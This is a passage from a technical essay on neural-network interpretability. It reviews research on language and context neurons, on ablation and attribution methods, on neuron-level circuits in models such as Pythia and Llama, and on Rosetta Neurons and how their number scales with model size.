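This is mixed evidence for the quantisation hypothesis. The model abruptly learned to detect German and to continue German sequences at about the same time, but it gradually learned to combine the two. The abrupt gains also coincided with a general improvement on both English and German. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the training schedule may be partly responsible, because Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises during the first part of training. If so, many abilities could appear together without each having its own threshold.

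Quirke and colleagues studied only one model size. Repeating the experiment on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would show whether it ever depends heavily on one German neuron, perhaps earlier in training, or relies on many neurons from the start.

### Context neurons in other models

Context neurons also exist outside the Pythia family. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The method uses the model's weights and a single sample text. As long as the general mix of tokens stays the same, some attention heads in that layer behave predictably, and their combined output is roughly a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. Researchers can use this sum to work out which contexts would activate each neuron, including neurons that were inactive on the sample text.

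In Pythia, context neurons are mostly in the middle layers. None can be in the first layer, because Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel and its first MLP layer receives only the current token. In GPT-2, the first MLP layer receives the output of the first attention layer. The position of a feature's neurons therefore depends partly on the model's design, so comparisons between model sizes are easier to interpret within one family than across several.

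More recent work on language neurons usually studies them in large groups. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares neurons that matter for only one language with neurons that several languages share. In the models it covers, each kind makes up very roughly 0.3% of all neurons. Models with better multilingual ability tend to have a higher proportion of shared neurons, both within model series and across families.

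If 0.3% of Pythia's neurons were exclusive to French, the smallest model would have about 37 of them and the largest about 1,570. If each contributed equally, removing one would do about 43 times less damage in the larger model, which is close to what Gurnee and colleagues found. But the German results don't support equal contributions, because one neuron in Pythia-70M mattered far more than the other detectors.

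Neuron counts also depend on the threshold researchers choose. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports 269 French neurons in Llama-3.1 at a 1% threshold and 1,786 at a 5% threshold. Tibetan has 1,492 at the 1% threshold, more than five times as many as French. This may be because French shares more of its neurons with related languages, which would leave fewer specific to it.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) found that switching off both the neurons specific to a language and those it shares with some other languages did more damage than switching off the specific ones alone. Removing all the shared neurons linked to one language did not significantly harm performance in other languages. A model could therefore lose its best French neuron and still get much of the same information from neurons that also respond to other languages.

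Removing many neurons also affects a model's recall of facts more than removing one. Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that predicted a person's sex, occupation or whether they were alive, and this had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. They suggest that the neuron may only respond to a fact the model has already worked out, or that other neurons may do the same job. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identified 3,000 neurons for each type of factual relation in a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching off the neurons for a relation lowered accuracy on it in nearly all the languages tested, even though the researchers had found them using only English prompts.

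These studies make it plausible that a feature in a large model depends on many neurons, but they don't compare the same feature in otherwise similar models of different sizes. For French, researchers could remove neurons from each Pythia model, starting with those that raise the French loss most when removed alone, and count how many it takes to raise that loss by 8%. One is enough in the smallest model. In the largest, it would take at least 40 if removing each one raised the loss by at most 0.2% and the effects added up. It could take far fewer if the neurons backed one another up, because removing any one would do little damage until the others were gone too.

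## Testing whether a neuron matters to the output

A neuron can detect plural subjects perfectly without affecting whether a model writes "is" or "are". If the neuron's output vector raises the scores of both verbs by the same amount, switching the neuron off doesn't change the choice between them.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes ablation experiments on classification networks. Most neurons had little effect on accuracy when removed, and the neurons that responded most selectively to one class were not reliably the ones that mattered.

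Ablation can show whether a neuron matters, but researchers have to decide which output to measure. The average loss on French text combines thousands of different predictions. To study a single prediction, researchers often measure the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablation also requires a replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation n is 4 after a singular subject and 6 after a plural one, and that both are equally common. Suppose also that the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2(n − 5). If these are the only two options, the model gives the correct verb a probability of 88%. The three usual kinds of ablation then have very different effects:

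| Ablation | New activation | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6, as before | 0.18 |
| Mean | 5 | 1.00 |
| Resampling | 4 or 6 at random | 1.63 |
| Zero | 0 | 7.21 |

Suppose a neuron indicates whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Replacing its activation with zero, its mean, or a value resampled from another input removes the same information, since the new activation no longer depends on the subject. With the mean, the model is uncertain whether the verb should be "is" or "are". With resampling, the neuron indicates the wrong grammatical number half the time. With zero, the model is almost certain of "is", so it is confidently wrong whenever the subject is plural.

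Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which is 5 in this example. No other replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average, because even a random replacement is a mixture of constants.

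One test used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. So most of the damage from the usual methods came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

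Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods by ablating a random half of the attention neurons in several models. These are coordinates inside the attention layers, not MLP neurons. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that two language models predicted correctly:

| Ablation | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 |
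| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Resampling | 26.0 to 29.9 | 17.9 to 27.0 |

Replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its mean did similar damage because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero. The difference could be larger for MLP neurons. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so its mean is above zero unless it never activates. Resampling may look worse here than it usually is, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text rather than ordinary sentences.

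The choice of ablation method also affects how many components seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a stripped-down model needed more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Many researchers instead take the replacement activation from a matched sentence. To study verb agreement, they run the model on "The keys on the cabinet", but give one neuron the activation it has on "The key on the cabinet". This changes what the neuron indicates about number and little else. But someone has to write the sentence pairs, and the method misses neurons that respond only to what the two sentences share. For example, a neuron that indicates that a verb comes next has the same activation on both sentences, so swapping its activation has no effect, even if the output depends on it.

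### Attribution as an estimate of ablation

Ablating the MLP neurons of Pythia-6.9B one at a time would take more than half a million runs on every text, so researchers often use attribution instead. Let F(a) be the output as a function of one neuron's activation a, with the input fixed. If a′ is the replacement, Taylor's theorem gives

F(a′) = F(a) + (a′ − a) · F′(a) + ½(a′ − a)² · F″(a) + …

Attribution keeps only the first-order term:

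effect of ablation = F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that this takes only two ordinary runs, to get a and a′, and one backward pass, to compute the gradients for every neuron.

The estimate is exact if F is a straight line. Otherwise the error comes from curvature, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains. Suppose F is the probability of the correct answer and equals σ(a), the S-shaped function from earlier sections. The neuron's activation is 5, and we want to predict the effect of setting it to 0. At 5, the probability is 0.993 and the output is saturated, meaning the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.0066. Attribution therefore predicts a change of −5 × 0.0066, or −0.033. But the probability at 0 is 0.5, so the true change is −0.493, about 15 times as large.

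The gradient can also overestimate the effect. If the activation starts at 0 and we replace it with 5, the gradient is 0.25 and the predicted change is 1.25, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

Integrated gradients, a method that needs more computation, averages the gradient at several points between a and a′. The average gradient at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 is 0.0987, which gives an estimate of −0.494, very close to the true value.

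The accuracy of attribution varies in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution estimates with measured effects for connections between components and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. The estimates tended to be about twice the measured effects. Marks and colleagues found attribution accurate for the latents of sparse autoencoders, except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated their effects.

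A few components may cause most of the error. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components, so measuring those exactly would remove most of it. But researchers who check only the highest-ranked neurons will miss any important one that attribution ranked low. *AtP* (2024) describes two causes of such misses, one of which is saturated attention. The paper recommends ablating random groups of low-ranked components to see whether any matter.

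### When another component takes over

Even exact ablation can miss neurons that matter when one can make up for the loss of the other. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 when the subject is plural, and the output is A + B, capped at 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Attribution also misses both neurons, because both gradients are zero when the sum is above the cap. Integrated gradients misses them too if it changes only one neuron at a time.

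In this example, both neurons are active all along, but a model can also compensate after a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect grew. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of a group of units that matters far more than any of its members alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct it was normally 17.9. Setting any one of four units to zero raised it to at most 18.5, setting any three to zero raised it to at most 24.9, and setting all four to zero raised it to about 1.6 million. Most of the critical units in this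 study are coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here, and some of the damage may come from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of removing a single MLP neuron is typically too small to measure. In a model with 250,880 neurons, removing one changed the loss on reasoning text by a median of 0.000024, well below the estimated noise level of 0.0001. Removing neurons in groups of 100 raised the loss for 90% of the 50 groups tested, although adding up the effects of removing each neuron alone predicted a fall for all 50.

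We therefore can't work out the effect of removing a group of neurons by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. For example, removing one French neuron from Pythia-6.9B raises the loss by 0.2%, but we can't infer from this how removing a hundred would affect the loss.

### Circuits made of neurons

Another approach is to keep a small set of components, called a circuit, and ablate the rest. Researchers score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it preserves:

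faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is the measured output, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs, and "nothing" means that every candidate component is ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with every candidate ablated and 3.3 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.8.

The second score, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit ablated. The ideal score is 0, since nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. Comparing the two scores reveals redundancy. In the example with A and B, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because B can still do the task.

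In 2024, Marks and colleagues used this kind of test to look for circuits in Pythia-70M for subject-verb agreement, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Fewer than 100 units from sparse autoencoders preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This seemed to show that neurons were a poor choice of unit, but they used "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including those that didn't come straight after a nonlinearity.

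*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which first appeared in January 2026, challenged this result. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same agreement task, using four sentence patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, set the rest to their means and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. The autoencoders used for comparison had eight latents for every dimension of the vectors they decomposed.

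They made two changes. The first was to use activations from inside the MLP layer, where the nonlinearity creates a privileged basis, instead of the coordinates of the layer's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents.

The second change replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which closed the remaining gap. RelP computes gradients as if the model's nonlinear parts were linear. For example, Llama's MLP layers use the function x · σ(x). Its true gradient is zero near x = −1.28, so ordinary attribution would give that input no credit. RelP treats σ(x) as a fixed number, about 0.22 at that point, and uses it as the gradient.

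RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Each signal's gradient is the value of the other signal, so multiplying each signal by its gradient gives both a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. The researchers used the altered gradients only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

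According to the paper's abstract, about 100 neurons are enough to control agreement, but the detailed results show near-perfect faithfulness and completeness at about 200. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the study counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Neurons also did nearly as well as latents in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *RelP* (2025) had already reported that the method found more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients.

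If anything, the comparison favored the autoencoders, because the test counted the whole error vector (the part of the model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct) as one unit. But the 200 neurons did not produce correct grammar alone, since the attention layers still ran normally and the other MLP neurons still contributed their average activations. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and the test sentences followed the same patterns as the ones used to choose the neurons.

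A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, either. In a 500-unit circuit for one of the sentence patterns, one neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another had negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seemed to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". A third was among the most important neurons at the subject, but its automatic description mentioned production processes.

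### From Dallas to Austin

The study also traced a task with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Anthropic researchers had used transcoders to find units for these steps in a different model. The new study looked for such units among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

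For the Dallas question, attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then tested each group by steering, which here means multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

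They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is good evidence that one neuron can strongly influence a specific answer in a model with 8 billion parameters. It is consistent with the tiny effect of the French neuron in Pythia-6.9B, because that experiment averaged over every kind of prediction in French text. A neuron that determines whether the answer is "Texas" or "Austin" would also have almost no effect on the average loss.

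The evidence for the complete chain of reasoning is weaker. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and left out 234 others that attribution had also marked as important. They also chose the steering strength separately for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 can push it far outside its normal range, which risks the same kind of spoofing as zero ablation.

### Do larger models need more neurons?

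*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) is the best comparison of circuits across model sizes, but its circuits are made up of attention heads and whole MLP layers, not individual neurons. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks, including subject-verb agreement and the task with Mary and John. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

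On the task with the two names, models with 160 million or more parameters used much the same algorithm. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and a third set copies the remaining name to the output. There were small differences, such as a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model didn't use.

Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But larger models also have more components. Pythia-70M has 54 attention heads and MLP layers in total, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. A circuit that always used a tenth of the components would also grow with the model, so the correlation doesn't show that larger models spread the task over a larger share of their components.

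Individual components also changed during training while performance stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, one head suddenly stopped copying names after 30 billion tokens. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that ability just as another head gained it. If a model can change which heads it uses without changing its algorithm, two models of different sizes may also use the same algorithm with quite different neurons.

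Tigges and colleagues found that models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. They take this as support for the quantisation hypothesis, in which models learn the most frequently used skills first. The result does support a common order of learning, but all the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, so they might also improve at similar times if they learned each skill gradually.

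Two later studies look at smaller units in models of several sizes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used attribution to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from a matched input. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. This shows that large models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task, but not how many they need, because the researchers fixed the share at 0.1% in advance.

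Qin and colleagues counted the units whose removal made a model collapse, in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The count ranged from 3 to 45, with no clear trend as model size increased. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 3 in the smallest model, 45 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 3 in the largest. But these units support the model's output in general, and most are not MLP neurons, so we can learn little from the counts about how a model stores a particular feature.

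There is therefore very little evidence on how the number of neurons that a feature or task needs changes with model size. The counts of 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 200 in Llama 3.1 8B don't establish that larger models concentrate the task in fewer neurons, because the two studies used different kinds of unit and different attribution methods, and the Llama study used a much higher standard of performance.

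A fairer test would be to repeat the 2026 method on every Pythia model, using the same sentences and counting how many MLP neurons each model needs to reach 80% faithfulness. Researchers would also have to check completeness at each size, because a larger model might need only 200 neurons to do the task but have several other sets of 200 that could also do it.

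## Neurons that recur across separately trained models

To match neurons across models, researchers run two separately trained models on the same inputs and look for pairs of neurons that are active in the same places. This doesn't require choosing a feature to look for, as sparse probing does, or an output to measure, as ablation does. Neurons that match are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, and counting them in models of increasing size shows how neurons change with scale.

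### From image models to GPT-2

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which introduced the term, compared eight vision models, including classifiers, models trained without labels and image generators. "Neuron" here mostly means a channel of a convolutional network. The researchers correlated the activations of each pair of neurons over many images and many positions in each image. Two neurons matched if each was among the five most similar to the other. With 1,600 generated images, they typically found around 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, the head and hands of the person holding it, outlines and skin tone.

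In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best match in the other four models. Models trained on the same text contain similar information, so some correlation would appear even if individual neurons had no special meaning. To measure this baseline correlation, they replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and searched for the best match again. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with real neurons was, on average, more than 0.5 higher than its correlation with mixtures.

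In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed this test, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. About 1,530 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons were universal, more than in the larger model. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small and only about 460 universal ones, so size can't be the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the number of universal neurons falls in larger models.

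Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to one rare feature. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded to a letter of the alphabet, a comma in the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property, or a topic such as medicine. Many were near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text.

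Neurons can also work similarly in different models without detecting a feature of the input. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has a very long output vector that barely changes the score of any token directly. But the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the final scores, so a large contribution from this neuron shrinks everything else. This brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. GPT-2 Small has a neuron that does the same.

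*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a small follow-up, tracked five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero had little effect. The second result is hard to believe, since it would mean the model barely needs about 95% of its MLP neurons. Comparing the effect of zeroing the universal neurons with that of zeroing an equal number of non-universal neurons from the same layers would be more convincing.

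### Matching neurons in larger models

Three of the researchers behind the original vision study later extended the method to much larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared neurons as follows:

1. Take two models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B.
2. Run both on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text on which EleutherAI trained Pythia.
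3. Line up the activations, since the models may split text into different tokens. If one model splits "unlocked" into "un", "lock" and "ed" and the other into "unlock" and "ed", average the first model's activations on "un" and "lock".
4. Calculate the correlation between every MLP neuron in one model and every MLP neuron in the other.
5. Keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning the one with the highest correlation.

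For example, neuron 7 in the first model may be most similar to neuron 30 in the second, while neuron 30 is most similar to neuron 12 in the first. Neurons 7 and 30 then don't match, but neurons 12 and 30 do if neuron 12 is also most similar to neuron 30.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The researchers also matched three families of vision models with image generators, using 50,000 generated images and models of up to about 5 billion parameters. In some comparisons, they required a neuron to have matches in two other families instead of one.

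In both language and vision, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was. From 40,000 to 2 million neurons, their number would grow about tenfold and their share would fall by nearly four fifths.

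### How solid is the power law?

Nearest neighbours can produce matches by luck. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a match, and the number of matches would grow with the size of the model. To check for this, Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks. They found very few matches and no steady growth with size. They also shuffled the activations of one trained model so that the two models' activations came from different pieces of text. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again without a clear trend. (Correlations between neurons in the same model are far from independent, which probably explains why there were so few.)

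Allowing more than one nearest neighbour produced more matches but similar exponents. For Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, the set of matches became more stable as the researchers used more text. These checks make it unlikely that chance explains the growth.

The evidence for an exact power law is weaker. Most of the curves have four to six model sizes, but the comparisons with GPT-2 and with the DINOv2 vision models have only three. The straight lines fitted on logarithmic axes had an R² of around 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but a value that high is easy to get with three points. Suppose the number of neurons grew tenfold twice, and the number of matches rose from 1,000 to 3,000 and then to 13,000. The exponent would be 0.48 for the first step and 0.64 for the second, but a straight line through all three points would still have an R² of 0.99.

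The matching rule also has no minimum correlation, so two neurons with a correlation of 0.2 can be each other's nearest neighbours if neither has a better partner. This may be why the number of matches grows with model size here, while GPT-2 Medium had fewer universal neurons than GPT-2 Small under the stricter test. Counting only matches above a fixed correlation would show whether the number of strongly matched neurons also grows. Repeating the comparison with random mixtures of neurons would also help, because larger models might represent more of the same information without having more of the same neurons, and neither of the two controls can distinguish these possibilities.

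DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, is an exception to this pattern, with no clear growth in Rosetta Neurons as model size increases. Its developers had changed the training procedure to keep some statistics of the internal representations close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this changed how the features were arranged among neurons.

### A model of competition for clean neurons

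To explain the slow growth, Dravid and colleagues assume that features are in superposition and that the most important ones get neurons that represent little else. These neurons are easy to match across models because the same feature dominates their activation in each model. Less important features are mixed together differently in each model.

Number the features from the most important to the least, and let wᵣ be the importance of feature r, meaning how much a clean representation of it would reduce the loss. The model assumes that importance follows a power law,

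wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1.

Each feature also has an isolation score, sᵣ, based on the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The score is the variance that the feature causes in that neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else. If French accounts for 6 units of variance in that neuron, other features for 2 and noise for 1, the score for French is 6 / (2 + 1) = 2.

The benefit of isolating feature r is wᵣ · log(1 + sᵣ). This formula comes from a standard result about reading a signal through noise. If the signal and noise both follow bell curves, a reading with isolation s removes ½ · log₂(1 + s) bits of uncertainty. Raising s from 0 to 1 removes half a bit, but raising it from 10 to 11 removes only 0.06 bits more.

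Isolation is also limited. The total variance of all the activations can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, N, and every neuron contains some minimum amount of noise. The isolation scores therefore can't add up to more than a constant times N. The network's problem is to maximise

w₁ log(1 + s₁) + w₂ log(1 + s₂) + …, where s₁ + s₂ + … ≤ κN

and κ is a constant.

As when a sparse autoencoder divides its latents between features, the best allocation makes a little extra isolation worth the same amount for every feature that gets any. A small increase in sᵣ is worth wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ). Setting this equal across features makes 1 + sᵣ proportional to r^(−β). If r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, then

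sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to r₀, and zero for all the others. When r₀ is large, these scores add up to roughly a constant times r₀^β. Since their sum is also κN, r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

Suppose a feature needs an isolation score of at least τ to produce a match. Features meet this threshold up to rank r₀ · (1 + τ)^(−1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of Rosetta Neurons also grows as N^(1/β). The model assumes that τ is above 1, so each matched feature has its own neuron, because two features can't both account for more than half of a neuron's variance.

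For example, if β = 5/3 (which gives an exponent of 0.6), r₀ = 1,000 and τ = 2, then about 517 features have Rosetta Neurons, and the isolation score of feature 100 is about 45. With ten times as many neurons, r₀ rises to about 4,000, the number of features with Rosetta Neurons to about 2,060, and the score of feature 100 to about 460.

As a network grows, features that already have clean neurons should get much cleaner ones. The remaining neurons should become more mixed on average, because the number of weakly isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect.

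### Does the model explain the exponent?

The model predicts that the number of matches will grow more slowly than the number of neurons, but it can't predict the exponent of 0.6 without a separate measurement of β, which Dravid and colleagues don't have. Any exponent between 0 and 1 fits some value of β above 1. In their simulations with β between 1.5 and 3, the matching procedure recovered exponents very close to 1/β. Because they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated activations, this result shows that the procedure would detect the pattern if it existed, but not that training produces it.

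If a feature's importance fell with rank as steeply as a quantum's use frequency does under the quantisation hypothesis, β would be about 1.08 and the number of Rosetta Neurons would grow as about N^0.92. Ten times as many neurons would then give 8.4 times as many matches, about twice as many as if the number grew as N^0.6. For networks of realistic size, N^(1/β) is only approximate when β is this close to 1. With κ = 1 and 128,000 neurons, the full formula gives a local exponent of 0.86, which is still well above the measured range.

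This calculation combines two theories whose units may differ, since a feature in the allocation model need not be a quantum. A feature's importance depends on both how often it is useful and how much it helps each time. The quanta exponent is also uncertain, because the clusters of Pythia gradients were consistent with values up to 1.44. That value would give an exponent of 0.69, just inside the range for Rosetta Neurons. A better test would be to ablate the matched neurons, rank them by how much the loss rises, and check whether the slope gives a β of about 5/3.

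Another problem is that the model allows single neurons to become extremely isolated. With β = 5/3, the most important feature gets nearly half of all the isolation, however large the network is. Because isolation requires variance, the neuron for that feature would need nearly half of the network's maximum variance. If each feature's isolation were capped at a fixed limit, such as 100, total isolation would be proportional to r₀ instead of r₀^β. In a large enough network, the number of Rosetta Neurons would then grow in proportion to N, and their average isolation would stop rising. The slow growth in the model therefore comes from its assumption that important features keep getting more of the available variance, which may not be possible in real networks.

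The model also cannot account for neuron splitting, because it assumes a fixed list of features that only become cleaner as networks grow. In sparse probing experiments on the Pythia models, however, some features matched a single neuron well in small models but less well in large ones.

### Do shared neurons become more selective?

The prediction about polarisation is easier to test than the exponent. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output vector with the vector the model uses to score each token, and calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities. Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. It is 0 for a bell curve, and would be about 7.7 if 50 out of 50,000 tokens instead had similarities ten standard deviations above the average of the others. A neuron that raises only the scores of years between 1700 and 2050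 would have a high value.

As Pythia models grew, the average for Rosetta Neurons increased, while the average for the other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same separation. But this measures a neuron's direct effect on the output rather than what activates it. A neuron in an early layer can respond to exactly one feature and still have a value near zero, because it affects the prediction only through later layers.

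For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of neurons judged to have a single feature rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and fell for other neurons. To test GPT-5.4's judgments, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When shown fewer images, it judged more neurons to have a single feature, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. The strongest activations can also misrepresent the full range of what a neuron responds to, as with the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia.

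Some of the increase could come from the matching itself, because a smaller share of neurons match in larger models. Suppose selectivity had the same distribution at every size, and the Rosetta Neurons were always the most selective ones. If the distribution were exponential with an average of 1, the top 10% would average 3.3 and the top 4% would average 4.2, even though no neuron had become more selective. But the average of the remaining neurons would also rise, from 0.74 to 0.87. In Pythia and the vision models that average fell, so the changing share can't explain the whole pattern.

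### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

The allocation model also implies that larger networks have Rosetta Neurons for less important features. To test this, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta Neuron in Pythia and sorted them by type of document. They then divided each type's share of these passages by its share of the text. For example, code makes up 12% of the text, so if 24% of the passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

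In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of the passages, and general prose and conversation made up less. Qwen2.5 also shifted towards code and mathematics, but random samples of other neurons showed no such trend in either family. This fits the sparse probe results, in which programming languages were among the features that became more concentrated in larger models.

The researchers explain the shift by arguing that specialised features are rarer and therefore less important. But conversation makes up only 4% of the text, a third as much as code, and it became less common among the passages, so the frequency of a document type doesn't predict the shift. The frequency of individual features might, since conversation may consist mostly of common words and constructions, while code contains many features that occur nowhere else.

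They also tested whether a single Rosetta Neuron could find JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. First, a language model labelled neurons in Pythia-6.9B from their strongest activations on the Pile. From those labelled as responding to JavaScript, the researchers chose the Rosetta Neuron with the strongest activations, and a non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer by the same rule. They scored each function by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-scoring functions, up to 16 million tokens in total. Finally, they trained GPT-2's 1.5-billion-parameter version on the selected code and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript:

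| Method of selection | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The difference between 3.02 and 3.01 is well within the margin of error, so the Rosetta neuron worked as well as the true labels. The non-Rosetta neuron selected a lot of PHP and other web code, but hardly more JavaScript than random selection did. Training on its choices still lowered perplexity much more than training on random ones, which suggests that related code also helped.

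The experiment is good evidence that one neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model can detect a specific feature almost perfectly, even on a new dataset. But it compared only one neuron of each kind for one language, so it is weak evidence that Rosetta Neurons are better detectors in general. The task was also easier than most real filtering because the researchers set the 16-million-token limit to match the amount of JavaScript in the collection, which someone without labels wouldn't know.

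### Why the average neuron may not become clearer

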